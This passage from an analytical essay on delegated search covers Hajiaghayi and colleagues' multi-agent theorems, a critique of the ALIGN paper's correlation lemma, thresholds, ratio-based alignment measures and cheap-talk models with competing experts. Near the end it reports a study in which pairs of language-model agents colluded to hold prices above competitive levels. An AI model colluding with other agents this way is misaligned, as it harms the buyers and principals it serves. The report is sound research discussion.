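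This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the *price of anarchy*, the principal's loss at the worst equilibrium. It also means that opposed utilities need not lead to a bad outcome, even in the example Hajiaghayi and colleagues built to produce one. But a principal who can't influence the agents' expectations can't be sure of getting the better equilibrium.

### Independent utilities

Hajiaghayi and colleagues write the independence assumption as a product distribution for agent $i$'s candidates,

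$$D_i = D_{i,x} \times D_{i,y},$$

with independent draws across agents.

Their theorem for this case assumes symmetric agents, with both $x$ and $y$ uniform on $[0,1]$. If the principal accepts any proposal, there is an approximate equilibrium in which every agent proposes the candidate with his highest $x$. She then gets the full first-best value. No agent can gain more than

$$\varepsilon = 1 - e^{-n^2/(2(n-1)^2)}$$

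by deviating alone. They proved this only for independent utilities because that case is tractable, and left positively correlated utilities as an open problem.

The proof uses an event we can call *agreement*. Suppose all of an agent's rivals propose their best candidates for the principal. The agent agrees with the principal if, among his candidates, the one that maximises $x^{k(n-1)} y$ also has the highest $x$. Agreement occurs when every agent agrees with her, and then nobody wants to deviate. When it fails, an agent can gain at most 1 by deviating, because no candidate is worth more than that to him. So the expected gain from deviating is at most the probability that agreement fails.

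Hajiaghayi and colleagues bound that probability in three steps:

1. They compare the agent's best candidate for the principal with one of his others, whose $x$ is a fraction $u$ of the best. He prefers to propose the other candidate only if its $y$, multiplied by $u^{k(n-1)}$, exceeds the $y$ of the best one. Since both values of $y$ are uniform and independent of $x$, this has probability $\tfrac12 u^{k(n-1)}$. In the running example, that is 19% for $u = 0.9$ and 2% for $u = 0.7$.
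2. They average over $u$. The agent's second-best candidate tempts him away with probability at most $1/(2n)$, his third-best with probability at most $1/(2n^2)$, and so on. A standard inequality for quantities that rise and fall together lets them multiply the chances that each candidate fails to tempt him. The result is that a single agent agrees with the principal with probability at least $e^{-n/(2(n-1)^2)}$.
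3. Different agents' candidates are independent, so the probability that all $n$ agents agree is at least the product of these bounds, $e^{-n^2/(2(n-1)^2)}$.

Adding agents makes each one more likely to agree, because it faces stronger competition, but it also increases the number who have to agree. Each agent's chance of disagreeing is about $1/(2n)$ when $n$ is large, so the bound on the probability that all of them agree approaches $e^{-1/2}$, or about 0.61, instead of 1. Hajiaghayi and colleagues checked the bound by simulating 5 to 400 agents with 10 to 1,000 candidates each, and found it almost tight for large $n$.

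The table gives the utility an agent may forgo by not deviating, on a scale where his best possible candidate is worth 1. The last column gives the most utility he could get with any strategy.

| Agents | Probability of agreement, at least | Utility an agent may forgo, at most | Most he can earn if rivals propose their best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
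| 5 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Limit | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0 |

### How weak the equilibrium is

Hajiaghayi and colleagues say that the principal gets the optimal utility if agents sacrifice "only a constant portion of their utility". But $\varepsilon$ is an absolute amount, and an agent's expected payoff shrinks as the number of agents grows. If his rivals all propose their best candidates, he can win at most $1/n$ of the time, so he can't earn more than $1/n$. The theorem allows him to forgo more than that for every $n$.

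An agent could therefore propose nothing and still count as playing an approximate best response. For the same reason, the theorem's conclusion doesn't require independence. Even if utilities were opposed, proposing the principal's favourite would lower an agent's utility by at most $1/n$, as long as utilities lay between 0 and 1.

The result is more convincing if we calculate how much an agent could gain by deviating. An agent who proposes his best candidate for the principal wins $1/n$ of the time. Since $x$ and $y$ are independent, that candidate is worth ½ to him on average, so he earns $1/(2n)$. He can't earn more than $1/n$, so he gains at most $1/(2n)$ by deviating. For four agents this bound is 0.125 rather than 0.59.

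With three candidates each, we can calculate the gain exactly. An agent who always maximises $x^9 y$ expects

$$1 - \int_0^1 \left(\frac{9}{8}s^{1/9} - \frac{s}{8}\right)^3 ds \approx 0.129,$$

where the expression in brackets is the probability that a random candidate has $x^9 y$ below $s$. If he simply proposes the principal's favourite, he expects 0.125. He gives up about 0.004, or 3% of what he could earn.

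The theorem's figure is much higher because it counts every case in which any of the four agents disagrees with the principal, although an agent's decision depends only on his own candidates. In the running example, a given agent agrees with the principal 91% of the time, while all four agree at once 68% of the time. The theorem also treats every disagreement as if it reduced the agent's utility by the maximum of 1, although he would often have lost anyway.

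Hajiaghayi and colleagues defend the approximate equilibrium on practical grounds. A true best response could be very hard to compute, because an agent has to consider everything his rivals might have found. They think it reasonable for him to follow the principal's recommendation instead and accept a slightly lower payoff. This argument is plausible if he gives up 3% of his payoff, but not if he gives up most of it.

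### A good equilibrium or every equilibrium

The theorem for independent utilities bounds the *price of stability*, the principal's loss at the best equilibrium, and that equilibrium may be only approximate. It shows that agents could reasonably all propose her favourites, but not that they will. So we can't compare it directly with the theorem for opposed utilities, which is about the worst equilibrium.

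The tolerance is large enough that other behaviour also satisfies it. Suppose each of the four agents ignores his chance of winning and proposes his own favourite. He wins a quarter of the time with a candidate worth 0.75 to him on average, so he earns 0.19. He couldn't earn more than 0.75 even if he always won, so he could gain at most 0.56 by deviating, which is below the 0.59 that the theorem allows. The principal gets only 0.80. This behaviour is less stable than the theorem's tolerance suggests, though, because an agent could earn 0.27 by taking his chance of winning into account.

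We can also get a guarantee that covers every equilibrium. Since agents don't propose candidates that are worse for both parties, each proposal is at least as good for the principal as that agent's favourite. With independent utilities, the $x$ of each favourite is just a random draw from the uniform distribution, and the best of $n$ such draws is worth

$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

on average. The principal gets at least this much at any equilibrium, which is 0.80 with four agents and 0.99 with a hundred. Under independent utilities, then, she doesn't have to hope for a good equilibrium if she can recruit many agents. Under opposed utilities the same argument guarantees very little, because each agent's favourite is his worst candidate for her.

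For independent utilities, Hajiaghayi and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't need an approximate equilibrium, by adding a mediator who sees all the candidates and privately recommends a proposal to each agent. The mediator recommends the principal's favourites when agreement occurs, and the strategies of some ordinary equilibrium otherwise. No agent gains by disobeying, and the principal gets at least $e^{-n^2/(2(n-1)^2)}$ of the first-best value, or about 61% with many agents. But this is less than the $n/(n+1)$ she gets without a mediator, and a mediator who can see every candidate could just tell her which one is best.

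### The twelve candidates without a threshold

The twelve uniform candidates show how much the principal gains from dividing them among agents when she doesn't know the distribution. A single agent has no rivals, so he proposes his favourite. This gives her the 0.08 already calculated if their utilities are opposed, and a random candidate, worth 0.50 on average, if they are independent.

Now suppose four agents hold three candidates each, and each proposes his own favourite. With opposed utilities, the principal gets the best of four worst candidates:

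$$1 - \int_0^1 (1 - q^3)^4\, dq = 1 - \frac34\cdot\frac67\cdot\frac9{10}\cdot\frac{12}{13} \approx 0.47.$$

With independent utilities, the principal gets the best of four random draws, worth 0.80 on average. These figures are the least she can expect from the four agents, since competition may lead them to propose options she likes better. If they all propose her favourites, she gets 0.92 in either case.

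Without a threshold, the principal may gain nothing when an agent searches through more candidates. A single agent with independent tastes gives her 0.50 whether he has twelve candidates or a thousand, because he chooses only by his own tastes. If his tastes are opposed to hers, having more candidates makes his proposal worse for her. Dividing the candidates among several agents lets her make part of the choice herself, because she picks from their proposals.

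A threshold also lets her take part in the choice. Suppose a single agent has independent utilities and she accepts only candidates worth at least $t$. He has an acceptable candidate with probability $1 - t^{12}$. His favourite among the acceptable ones is equally likely to lie anywhere between $t$ and 1, so she expects

$$(1 - t^{12}) \cdot \frac{1+t}{2}.$$

This reaches its maximum of 0.85 at a threshold of about 0.76. In this case, setting a threshold helps the principal more than adding three agents who ignore the competition.

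She can also set a threshold for four agents. If they have independent utilities and each proposes his favourite acceptable candidate, the best threshold is about 0.67 and gives her 0.90.

| Utilities and threshold | One agent | Four agents who propose their favourites | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed, no threshold | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Opposed, best threshold | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Independent, no threshold | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
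| Independent, best threshold | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Most of the gain from dividing the candidates therefore disappears once the principal can set a good threshold. With independent utilities, four agents improve her payoff by 0.30 if she accepts anything, but by only 0.05 if she already uses the best threshold. Much of the benefit of recruiting them is that it compensates for her not knowing the distribution, which she would need to set that threshold.

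However, a threshold works well only if that knowledge is correct. Suppose the principal believes the candidates are uniform on $[0,1]$, but none is worth more than 0.7. If she delegates to one agent with a threshold of 0.76, she rejects everything and gets nothing. If she accepts any proposal from four agents with independent utilities, she gets at least $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$, compared with 0.35 from a single agent without a threshold.

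## Positive correlation between principal and agents

A positive correlation between the principal's utility and the agents' raises what she gets from any one agent, so competition adds less. In the extreme case, each agent ranks candidates exactly as the principal does. If one such agent holds all twelve uniform candidates, he proposes the best one, which is worth 12/13 (about 0.92) on average, with no rivals and no threshold. If four such agents hold three candidates each, she picks the best of their four proposals and again gets 0.92. A threshold would only hurt her. For example, the threshold of 0.76, which is best for a single agent with independent tastes, would lower her average payoff here by about 0.03, because she would sometimes refuse the best candidate.

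The principal still gains from agents who bring new candidates. One fully aligned agent with three candidates gives her an expected utility of 0.75. A second agent with three more raises this to 0.86, a third to 0.90 and a fourth to 0.92.

### Splitting a pool and enlarging it

To model cases between independence and perfect agreement, suppose that each candidate's $y$ equals its $x$ with probability $\rho$ and is otherwise an independent uniform draw. The correlation between $x$ and $y$ is then $\rho$.

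An agent with $m$ candidates and no rivals proposes his favourite, whose $y$ is $m/(m+1)$ on average. Its $x$ equals its $y$ with probability $\rho$ and averages ½ otherwise, so the principal expects

$$\frac12 + \rho\left(\frac{m}{m+1} - \frac12\right).$$

If four agents hold three candidates each and all propose their favourites, she takes the best of the four and expects

$$1 - \int_0^1 \big(\rho v^3 + (1-\rho)v\big)^4\,dv.$$

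| Correlation | One agent, three candidates | One agent, twelve candidates | Four agents, three candidates each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

A principal who starts with one agent and three candidates and recruits three more agents with three candidates each moves from the second column to the last. With independent utilities she gains 0.30, all from dividing the candidates among the agents. With perfect agreement she gains 0.17, all from the larger pool of candidates. At a correlation of 0.5 she gains 0.26, about a third from the larger pool and two thirds from dividing it.

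The values in the last column are for agents who ignore their rivals, so competition could still raise them towards 0.92. It could add up to 0.12 at zero correlation, 0.04 at a correlation of 0.5 and nothing at a correlation of 1.

As with independent utilities, a good threshold removes most of the gain from splitting the pool of candidates among several agents. At a correlation of 0.5, a single agent with twelve candidates gives the principal 0.88 if she sets a threshold of about 0.70. Splitting the pool among four agents gives her 0.91 with a threshold of about 0.64, a gain of 0.03. If she accepts anything, the gain from splitting is 0.17.

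### What ALIGN assumes

Zhu and colleagues aim to extend the theory of several agents from independent utilities to positively correlated ones, a case Hajiaghayi and colleagues had left open. Their principal knows nothing about the distributions, and their agents can't see each other's proposals. They make the usual assumption for handling ties, and also assume that all agents are symmetric and that the principal-agent correlation is not negative. They also give every agent the same utility function, but they mention this in the set-up and don't list it as an assumption.

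Part (a) of their main theorem compares one agent with several who share the same number of candidates. For any rule the principal could use with the single agent, some single-proposal rule with several agents gives her at least as much in equilibrium. Part (b) is the claim that she can get the full first-best value in an approximate equilibrium.

### Does part (a) need correlation?

Part (a) is a weak inequality, although the introduction to *ALIGN* claims "strict performance improvement" over a single agent. The improvement is zero under perfect agreement, which satisfies all the assumptions.

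The one-sentence proof combines Kleinberg and Kleinberg's reduction to single proposals with the theorem of Hajiaghayi and colleagues on splitting one agent's candidates among several. Neither result restricts how $x$ and $y$ are related, so the splitting argument works just as well for agents whose tastes are opposed to the principal's. It also works when agents hold different numbers of candidates.

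The argument needs the shared utility function because whoever ends up with the single agent's favourite candidate must like it as much as he did. Suppose the principal replaces a fully aligned agent with four agents whose utilities are independent of hers. The correlation is zero or more in both cases, so the third assumption holds. But if she accepts any proposal and the new agents propose their favourites, her payoff falls from 0.92 to 0.80. The theorem excludes this case only because the new agents have different tastes from the old one.

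In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues argue that the symmetry and correlation assumptions are necessary, citing two results by Hajiaghayi and colleagues. In the first, the super-agent can force the principal to accept a poor candidate when she sets no threshold. In the second, agents with opposed tastes reach an equilibrium in which they all propose their worst candidates for her.

These examples show that some guarantees fail without the assumptions, but *ALIGN* doesn't prove those guarantees. The example with opposed tastes concerns the worst equilibrium, whereas part (b) guarantees only that a good approximate equilibrium exists, and the game in that example also has a good equilibrium. When utilities lie between 0 and 1, the tolerance in part (b) is larger than any utility an agent could give up by playing the equilibrium it describes, whatever his tastes. So neither part of the theorem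 depends on the correlation being positive.

### The claim that she gets the first-best value

The proof of part (b) closely follows the one for independent utilities and again uses agreement, the event that every agent does best by proposing the principal's favourite. Zhu and colleagues let utilities fall as low as $-1$, so an agent can lose up to 2 by not deviating when agreement fails. This doubles the tolerance, to 1.18 for four agents and 0.79 in the limit.

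The proof also uses a different payoff from *ALIGN*. *ALIGN* multiplies an agent's own value for his proposal by a score that runs from $+1$ for the top rank to $-1$ for the bottom. In the proof, each agent maximises his chance of winning times his value, which is the winner-only payoff.

The two payoffs can favour opposite choices. Suppose one of two agents has two candidates that would each rank first with probability 0.3. He values one at 0.8 and the other at 0.2. With scores of $+1$ for ranking first and $-1$ otherwise, he expects $-0.32$ from the first candidate and $-0.08$ from the second, so he proposes the one he likes less. The principal is indifferent between them, so his proposal breaks the assumption that agents don't propose candidates that are worse for one party and no better for the other.

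Part (b) further assumes that each agent generates his candidates independently. The abstract's claim to accommodate correlated candidates therefore holds for part (a), where the splitting argument works separately for each set of candidates the agents might find, but not for part (b). In part (b), the chance of beating $k(n-1)$ rival candidates is $x^{k(n-1)}$ only if they are independent draws, and the proof also relies on independence when it multiplies the agents' probabilities of agreement together. The correlation that part (b) adds is between $x$ and $y$ for a single candidate.

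### The lemma on agreement

To get from independent utilities to correlated ones, Zhu and colleagues prove as a lemma that if $x$ and $y$ are positively correlated, an agent is at least as likely to agree with the principal as under independence. This seems obvious, since an agent who tends to like what the principal likes should be less tempted by his other candidates.

The proof fixes the $x$ values of an agent's candidates and orders them so that $x_1$ is the highest. The agent agrees with the principal if, for every other candidate $j$,

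$$\frac{y_1}{y_j} \;\geq\; \left(\frac{x_j}{x_1}\right)^{k(n-1)}.$$

Zhu and colleagues then compare the correlated case with the independent one. They argue that correlation makes the agent's value for the best candidate higher than a random draw of $y$, and his value for each of the others lower. This can only raise the ratio on the left, so agreement becomes more likely.

This argument has two gaps. First, it assumes that $y$ *rises stochastically* with $x$, meaning that a candidate with a higher $x$ always has at least as good a chance of a $y$ above any given level. Positive correlation is a weaker condition, because it describes only an average tendency, and a counterexample shows that the lemma is false as stated. Suppose an investigator values projects exactly as the agency does, except that he values those worth more than 0.9 to the agency at only 0.01, because he would have to hand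 them over to a consortium. The correlation between his values and the agency's is still about 0.51. But if he has three projects and faces three rivals with three each, he agrees with the agency 86% of the time, compared with 91% if his tastes were independent of the agency's.

The other gap remains even if $y$ rises stochastically with $x$. The proof assumes that the agent values every candidate except the best less than a random draw. But with three uniform candidates, the second-best is above the distribution's median half the time, and with ten, 99% of the time. The agent then tends to value it more than a random draw, and correlation makes it more tempting to propose. These near-best candidates matter most, because proposing one barely reduces the agent's chance of winning.

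### What agreement depends on

With many agents and many candidates per agent, we can calculate the probability of agreement directly. Suppose an agent's best two candidates are worth $x_1$ and $x_2$ to the principal.

1. Given $x_1$, his other $k-1$ candidates are uniform below it, so $V = (x_2/x_1)^{k-1}$ is uniform on $[0,1]$.
2. The runner-up tempts him if $(x_2/x_1)^{k(n-1)}\,y_2 > y_1$. For large $k$ this is roughly $V^{n-1} > y_1/y_2$.
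3. If $y_1 < y_2$, this happens with probability $1 - (y_1/y_2)^{1/(n-1)}$, which is about $\ln(y_2/y_1)/n$ when $n$ is large. If $y_1 \geq y_2$, it never happens.
4. Both candidates have $x$ close to 1, so $y_1$ and $y_2$ are like two independent draws, $y$ and $y'$, of the agent's value for a near-best candidate. Each is equally likely to be the larger. The average number of tempted agents among all $n$ therefore approaches $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}|\ln y - \ln y'|$.

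Candidates ranked third or lower add a negligible amount, and the agents' candidates are independent. The probability that every agent agrees with the principal therefore tends to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|\ln y - \ln y'\big|\Big).$$

If $y$ is uniform and independent of $x$, the average difference in logarithms is 1 and the limit is $e^{-1/2}$, or about 0.61, as Hajiaghayi and colleagues found. The formula depends only on how much an agent's values differ, in proportion, among the candidates that are nearly best for the principal, and not on the correlation between $x$ and $y$.

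Agreement can become less likely even when $y$ rises stochastically with $x$. Suppose a coin flip determines the agent's value for each candidate. On heads it is $(1+x)/2$, and on tails it is a random number between 0 and ½, independent of $x$. Overall, $y$ is still uniform on $[0,1]$, and its correlation with $x$ is 0.25. But the agent values near-best candidates at almost 1 on heads and at no more than ½ on tails, and as a result the probability of agreement tends to 0.58.

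| The agent's value for a candidate worth $x$ to the principal | Correlation | Limit of the probability of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on $[0,1]$, independent of $x$ | 0 | 0.61 |
| Uniform on $[½,1]$, independent of $x$ | 0 | 0.89 |
| Coin flip between $(1+x)/2$ and a random value below ½ | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| $x$ with probability ¼, otherwise a separate uniform draw | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| $x$ up to 0.9, and 0.01 above that | 0.51 | 1 |
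| $x$ up to 0.9, and either 1 or 0.001 above that, with equal chances | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| $x$ | 1 | 1 |

With three rivals, the investigator who dislikes the largest projects agrees with the agency less often than an independent investigator does, but with many rivals he almost always agrees. This is because strong competition forces everyone to choose among projects above 0.9, all of which he dislikes equally. An agent who loves half the best candidates and has almost no use for the other half is a much worse case, even though his values have a 0.74 correlation with the principal's.

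Stochastic dominance does limit the damage. Let $F(y)$ be the share of near-best candidates that the agent values at $y$ or less. For values between 0 and 1, the exponent in the limit can also be written as

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big|\ln y - \ln y'\big| = \int_0^1 \frac{F(y)\,\big(1-F(y)\big)}{y}\,dy.$$

If $y$ is uniform overall and rises stochastically with $x$, then $F(y)$ can't exceed $y$. The integral is largest when $F$ is as close to ½ as this bound allows, as in the coin example. So 0.58 is the lowest possible limit under these conditions, and the lemma's value for the probability of agreement is too high by at most about 0.03 when there are many agents and candidates. If $x$ and $y$ are merely correlated, the limit can be arbitrarily close to zero.

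A low probability of agreement need not harm the principal much, though. Suppose the agent with a correlation of 0.74 is one of 100 agents with 100 candidates each. If his rivals propose their best, he proposes a second-choice candidate only when it is so close to his best that its chance of winning is at least a thousandth as high. Its $x$ is then within 0.1% of his best candidate's.

### A guarantee for every equilibrium

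Positive dependence gives the principal a benefit that doesn't rely on an approximate equilibrium. With independent utilities and uniform $x$, she gets at least $n/(n+1)$ at any equilibrium, because each agent's favourite is as good for her as a random draw.

The same bound holds when $y$ rises stochastically with $x$. The higher a candidate's $x$, the more likely the agent is to value it above all his others, so his favourite is at least as good for the principal as a random draw. The result requires different agents' candidates to be independent, but it doesn't require anyone to give up any utility, and it holds in bad equilibria as well as good ones.

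This argument needs more than positive correlation. If every investigator dislikes projects above 0.9 and has many to choose from, his favourite is almost always just below 0.9. Adding more investigators doesn't raise the agency's payoff above 0.9 if they all propose their favourites.

### Measuring alignment by a ratio

Correlation averages over all candidates, so it can hide a severe disagreement about the few that matter. *Delegated Online Search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) uses a different measure. It takes the smallest number $\beta \geq 1$ such that, for every candidate,

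$$\frac1\beta \;\leq\; \frac{y}{x} \;\leq\; \beta.$$

At $\beta = 1$ the two utilities are identical. At $\beta = 2$ neither party ever values a candidate at more than twice what the other does. (In the journal version, Braun, Hahn and colleagues (2024), in *Delegated online search*, call this number $\gamma$ and use $\beta$ for the number of different values the agent can have.)

This measure gives the principal a guarantee when a single agent can see all his candidates, even if she sets no threshold. His favourite is worth at least as much to him as her favourite is. For each of these two candidates, his value and hers differ by a factor of at most $\beta$, so his proposal gives her at least $1/\beta^2$ of the first-best value. Correlation can't provide a bound like this, because it doesn't restrict the agent's value for any particular candidate.

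An agent can rank candidates in the opposite order from the principal even when $\beta$ is small. If $x$ is uniform on $[½,1]$ and $y = 1.5 - x$, their correlation is $-1$, but $\beta$ is only 2. The agent always proposes the candidate the principal likes least, yet she still gets at least half the value of her best one. By contrast, if $x$ and $y$ are independent and uniform on $[0,1]$, no finite $\beta$ exists, since a candidate worth nearly 1 to her may be worth almost nothing to him.

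Braun and colleagues introduced the measure for *online* search, in which a single agent finds candidates one at a time. He must propose or permanently discard each one before he sees the next, and the search ends with his first proposal. A financial consultant faces this problem when investment opportunities expire quickly.

The principal can lose much more by delegating in this setting. When the agent sees all $k$ candidates first, a good threshold guarantees her a share of one half. Here she may get only a share of order $1/k$, because the agent keeps waiting for a candidate he likes better and passes over ones that would have been good for her. She can make him propose earlier by refusing later candidates, but then she loses those. The worst cases require an agent who values some candidates enormously more than others.

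Braun and colleagues give an example with two rounds:

| Round | Probability | Value to the agent | Value to the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 16 | 4 |

If the principal could search for herself, she would take the candidate worth 8 to her if it appeared in the first round and otherwise wait for the second, which gives her 5 on average. If she is willing to accept the candidate that the agent values at 16, he always waits for it, and she gets at most 4. She does better to accept only the candidate worth 8 in the first round and the one he values at 2 in the second, which gives her 4.25. She refuses a candidate that is as good for her as the one she accepts in the second round, because the chance of getting it would make him pass over the candidate worth 8. In this example $\beta$ is 4.

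To apply that rule, she has to know what the agent thinks of a proposal. The two candidates in the second round are both worth 4 to her, and if she can't tell them apart, she can get at most 4.

For larger problems, Braun and colleagues show that the principal can secure a share of order $1/\log\beta$ when she sees both her own values and the agent's. No rule can guarantee a share of higher order than $\log\log\beta/\log\beta$. When she can't see the agent's values, her guarantee falls to order $1/\beta$, and she can't improve on that order without knowing in advance what values he could have. With that knowledge, a share of order $1/\sqrt\beta$ remains possible in principle, but nobody has found a rule that achieves it.

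These results cover one agent, but the ratio also bounds agreement among several agents who see all their candidates before choosing. With $x$ uniform on $[0,1]$, an agent's values for near-best candidates must all lie between $1/\beta$ and $\beta$. The logarithms of these values differ most on average when half of the candidates are worth $\beta$ to the agent and the other half $1/\beta$. The average difference is then $\ln\beta$, so in the limit of many agents and candidates, the agents agree with probability at least $1/\sqrt\beta$. This bound is 0.71 for $\beta = 2$ and 0.50 for $\beta = 4$, whatever the correlation between the agents' values and the principal's.

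## When agents share a bias or an objective with one another

Agents can share tastes that the principal doesn't have. How this correlation affects her depends on what an agent gains when a rival's proposal wins.

When the two laboratories both want a microscope and the winner keeps it, payoffs are winner-only and each laboratory still tries to beat the other. Four such laboratories with three projects each give the agency at least 0.80, as before. But if the microscope goes into a building they all use, every laboratory gains no matter who wins. They then have outcome payoffs and a common utility, so they have no reason to compete.

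### A common utility and outcome payoffs

Suppose four agents with outcome payoffs and a common utility hold the twelve uniform candidates, and $x$ and $y$ are independent. If the agents can compare their candidates, they propose only the one they all like best. Its value to the principal is a random draw, so she gets 0.50 on average. A hundred agents would also give her 0.50, because together they act as a single agent. The earlier guarantee of $n/(n+1)$ doesn't apply because it requires every agent to propose something, and here only one does.

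Even agents who can't communicate have a reason to hold back some proposals. If an agent proposes a favourite worth only 0.3 to him, it might beat a rival's proposal that he would have liked better. If each agent proposes his favourite only when he values it above a common cutoff, the best cutoff for the agents is about 0.74.

| What the four agents do | Average value to the agents | Average value to the principal |
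|---|---|---|
| Each proposes his favourite | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Each proposes his favourite only if he values it above 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| They propose only their joint favourite | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| They propose only their joint favourite among candidates above a threshold of 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The last row matches the result for a single agent who faces the best threshold. So when agents coordinate, a threshold still protects the principal, but competition doesn't.

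How much coordination hurts the principal also depends on how closely the agents' common utility resembles hers. In the earlier model of positive correlation, four agents who coordinate give her what one agent with twelve candidates would. At a principal-agent correlation of 0.5, she gets 0.71, instead of 0.88 without coordination. When the agents are fully aligned with her, at a correlation of 1, she gets 0.92 either way.

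### Collusion

Agents with winner-only payoffs can also gain by coordinating, but they need a way to share the proceeds. If the agency funds a project every year, four investigators could agree that only the one whose favourite project is worth the most to him will apply. Each would win a quarter of the time with a project worth 0.92 to him, for an average of 0.23 a year. If they instead proposed the agency's favourites, each would average only about 0.125. The agreement would cut the agency's payoff from 0.92 to 0.50. It is hard to sustain, because an investigator can exaggerate how much he values his project, or break his promise and apply anyway.

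The theory of delegated search does not model such agreements. Bechtel and Dughmi let agents communicate only with the principal, and Hajiaghayi and colleagues consider only deviations by one agent at a time. In *ALIGN*, all agents share a utility function, and they compete only because the proof gives a payoff to the winner alone.

Some evidence on collusion between language models comes from markets in which they set prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of similar, patient models kept prices above the competitive level. Collusion weakened when the two models were less alike, but not when they differed only in size, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. When the prompt told two patient models not to collude, their prices fell close to cost. The models could react to each other's prices, so these results are most relevant to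 a principal who consults the same agents repeatedly and lets them see each other's proposals.

### Advice from one expert

Often the principal can choose an action herself but lacks the information to choose well. Agents then report what they know instead of proposing candidates, and we can call them experts. An expert cares about which action the principal takes, not whose report she followed, so he has an outcome payoff.

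For example, an agency has to decide the size of a grant. The right size, $\theta$, is uniform on $[0,1]$, and the agency's loss is the square of the difference between the grant and $\theta$. An investigator knows $\theta$ but would like the grant to be $1/12$ larger than that. The agency can't check his report. Economists call such advice *cheap talk*, and the standard model of it comes from a 1982 article by Crawford and Sobel.

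If the agency believed any figure he gave, he would add $1/12$ to the truth. But he can credibly say whether the right size is below or above $1/3$. The agency then awards $1/6$ or $2/3$, the midpoint of the range he indicates. He would like $5/12$ when $\theta$ is exactly $1/3$, which is halfway between these awards, so he has no reason to misreport on either side of the cutoff.

Without advice the agency awards ½ and its expected loss is $1/12$, or about 0.083. With his advice the loss is

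$$\frac{1}{12}\left[\left(\frac13\right)^3 + \left(\frac23\right)^3\right] = \frac{1}{36} \approx 0.028.$$

With this bias, no report that divides the range more finely is credible.

### A second expert

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, studied a principal who can consult two experts, one after the other. They found that consulting both rather than one never helps the principal if the experts are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions.

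We can see the difference by extending the grant example. Let the first expert say whether the right size is below a cutoff $t$. If it isn't, the second says whether it is above a higher cutoff $s$. The agency awards the midpoint of whichever of the three ranges they indicate. If the experts' biases are $b_1$ and $b_2$, each is indifferent at his own cutoff when

$$t + b_1 = \frac12\left(\frac t2 + \frac{t+s}{2}\right), \qquad s + b_2 = \frac12\left(\frac{t+s}{2} + \frac{s+1}{2}\right).$$

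Solving these gives

$$t = \frac{1 - 8b_1 - 4b_2}{3}, \qquad s = 2t + 4b_1.$$

If both experts want $1/12$ too much, $t$ is 0 and $s$ is $1/3$. The lowest range disappears, leaving the same two ranges as with one expert and the same loss of 0.028. If the second expert wants $1/12$ too little, the cutoffs are $2/9$ and $7/9$ and the loss falls to 0.016. The agency can believe an expert who speaks against his own interest, either because he wants large grants and says that this grant should be small or because he wants small grants and says that it should be large.

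The result for like-minded experts depends on the order in which they speak. Suppose both want too much, they report simultaneously, and the agency uses the lower figure. If one tells the truth, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because the agency ignores the higher figure. He wouldn't want to understate either. Truthful reports are therefore an equilibrium, and the agency loses nothing.

When the experts report in turn, the first can inflate his figure by $1/12$ and the second, who wants the same thing, can repeat it. If they report simultaneously, they could agree on an inflated figure beforehand. So like-minded experts can be useful if the agency can keep them from coordinating, as it must also do with agents who propose candidates.

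Opposed experts don't necessarily reveal everything either. Krishna and Morgan prove that two experts who each speak once, in turn, never reveal the state fully. If the experts are opposed, however, a longer debate with a chance for rebuttal may make full revelation possible.

### When similar experts can help

The agency can also learn more from experts with similar biases if the decision has several parts. Suppose it has to decide how much of a grant to spend on equipment and how much on staff. One expert wants too much equipment and the other wants too many staff, so both want the agency to overspend. The agency can ask each expert only about the item he has no bias about, and both then tell the truth.

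Marco Battaglini developed this argument in 2002. It works whenever the two experts' biases don't lie along the same line and the decision can vary freely in every direction. If both experts want extra equipment and staff in the same proportions, the agency can't separate the questions this way.

The method is again vulnerable to collusion. If the experts' biases are the same size, both would gain if each overstated the item he judges fairly by half the size of the bias. Each would accept a small error on that item in exchange for getting closer to what he wants on the other.

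A like-minded panel can even be better than a mixed one when experts have evidence that they can hide but not fake. Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee studied this choice in 2018. In a simple example, a project has an even chance of working, and the agency estimates the probability that it works. The agency's loss is the squared difference between that estimate and the outcome, which is 1 if the project works and 0 if it doesn't. Each expert has a 50% chance of finding proof of whether the project works. An enthusiast shows only favourable proof, and a sceptic shows only unfavourable proof. The table gives the agency's expected loss, which would be 0.25 without any experts.

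| Panel | Experts find proof independently | Experts find the same proof or none |
|---|---|---|
| One enthusiast | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Two enthusiasts | 0.100 | 0.167 |
| An enthusiast and a sceptic | 0.125 | 0.125 |

If a lone enthusiast stays silent, the agency can infer that the project has a 33% chance of working. If two enthusiasts who search independently both stay silent, the chance falls to 20%. But if the two always find the same proof, the second adds nothing and the agency should replace him with a sceptic. So whether the agency should want like-minded experts depends on how much their information overlaps as well as on their biases.

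### A user and several AI providers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2025) applies the theory of competing experts to AI. A user must choose an action $a$ without knowing the state of the world $\theta$, and several companies offer models that have relevant information. None of these companies wants exactly what she wants. For example, a doctor might consult models sponsored by drug manufacturers, where each manufacturer wants her to prescribe its own products.

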